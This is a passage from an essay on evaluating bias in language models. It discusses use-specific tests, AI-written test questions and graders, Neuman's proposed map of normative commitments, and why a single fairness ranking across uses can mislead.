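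This division of labour works less well for a chatbot that people use for anything. Anthis and colleagues want developers to publish information about how people actually use their models, so that outsiders can test the most common and most consequential uses. They also suggest using AI to write test questions and grade the answers, but warn that the grader may share the faults of the model it grades. Some uses will still go untested, including those nobody has thought of yet.

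General tests might therefore still be useful as early warnings, because they cost little to run and a developer can use them before a model has any users. The 2024 dialect experiments gave such a warning when they identified a pattern that Törnberg later found with newer models and a more realistic task. A bad result is a reason to investigate, but a good result should count for much less, since the models Törnberg tested passed a test based on names and failed one based on dialect. Before relying on a warning, developers would also need to know how often it is false, and nobody has measured that for most bias benchmarks.

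In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes that bias should no longer be the main way of describing how a model treats people. Neuman argues that the word covers statistical error, stereotypes, discrimination and political disagreement, which have no common cause or remedy, and that every accusation of bias relies on some idea of justice. Neuman would replace the single scale from biased to unbiased with "a map of normative commitments". Researchers would ask whose welfare a model's judgements give weight to, whether those judgements protect liberty when this makes people worse off overall, and whether they favour equal outcomes, fair procedures or compensation for past injustice. Researchers would also check whether the judgements stay the same when only the people's identities change.

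Such a map would reveal some hidden assumptions. Neuman points out that a model which consistently appeals to rights, tolerance and inclusion has a recognisable moral outlook, and that calling it unbiased makes that outlook the standard for judging all others. With the map, someone who rejects the outlook could at least see where the disagreement lies. The flip test in the reasoning study would fall under treating like cases alike, and the group gap under equal outcomes.

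But a map of moral commitments can't replace an account of harm. It could show that a model's judgements favour fair procedures without revealing that the model evades questions from Black users. A map also depends on the model's judgements being fairly stable, but the same model can look biased in one writing task and not in another. A map would be most useful for models that advise people on moral or political questions, because people use those models for their judgements. For hiring software, it could help an employer choose the moral standard for judging bias, but someone would still have to find out which applicants lose interviews.

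### Comparing models without a single score

A common objection to defining bias separately for each use is that it makes models impossible to compare. If one developer measures bias in refusals and another in bedtime stories, a buyer can't tell whose model is better. In *The AI Fairness Myth*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) say that fairness depends on context but accept that a single definition would allow "more consistent and comparable evaluations across different systems and contexts".

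The objection confuses two kinds of comparison. Researchers can compare several models on one use as long as they all test the same behaviour with the same prompts and measure, as Törnberg did with 19 models. A precise definition makes such comparisons easier.

A use-by-use approach doesn't provide a single ranking of models for all purposes, but such a ranking can mislead. Suppose model A wrongly rejects 2% more suitable women than suitable men, and 80% of its bedtime stories about scientists have male heroes. For model B, the figures are 10% and 55%. An employer should prefer A, and a publisher of children's books should prefer B. To rank the models overall, someone would have to decide how many skewed stories are as bad as one lost interview, and the answer would depend on who wanted the ranking.

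Regulators and journalists may still want an overall verdict, and a small company may not be able to afford its own tests. Developers could meet part of this need by reporting results for an agreed list of uses, each with a stated harm and a way to measure it. Choosing the list would be a moral decision as well as a technical one, because a harm that isn't on it would be easy to overlook. Developers might also train their models to do well on the listed tests, so someone would have to replace the prompts regularly while keeping enough old ones to compare new models with earlier ones.
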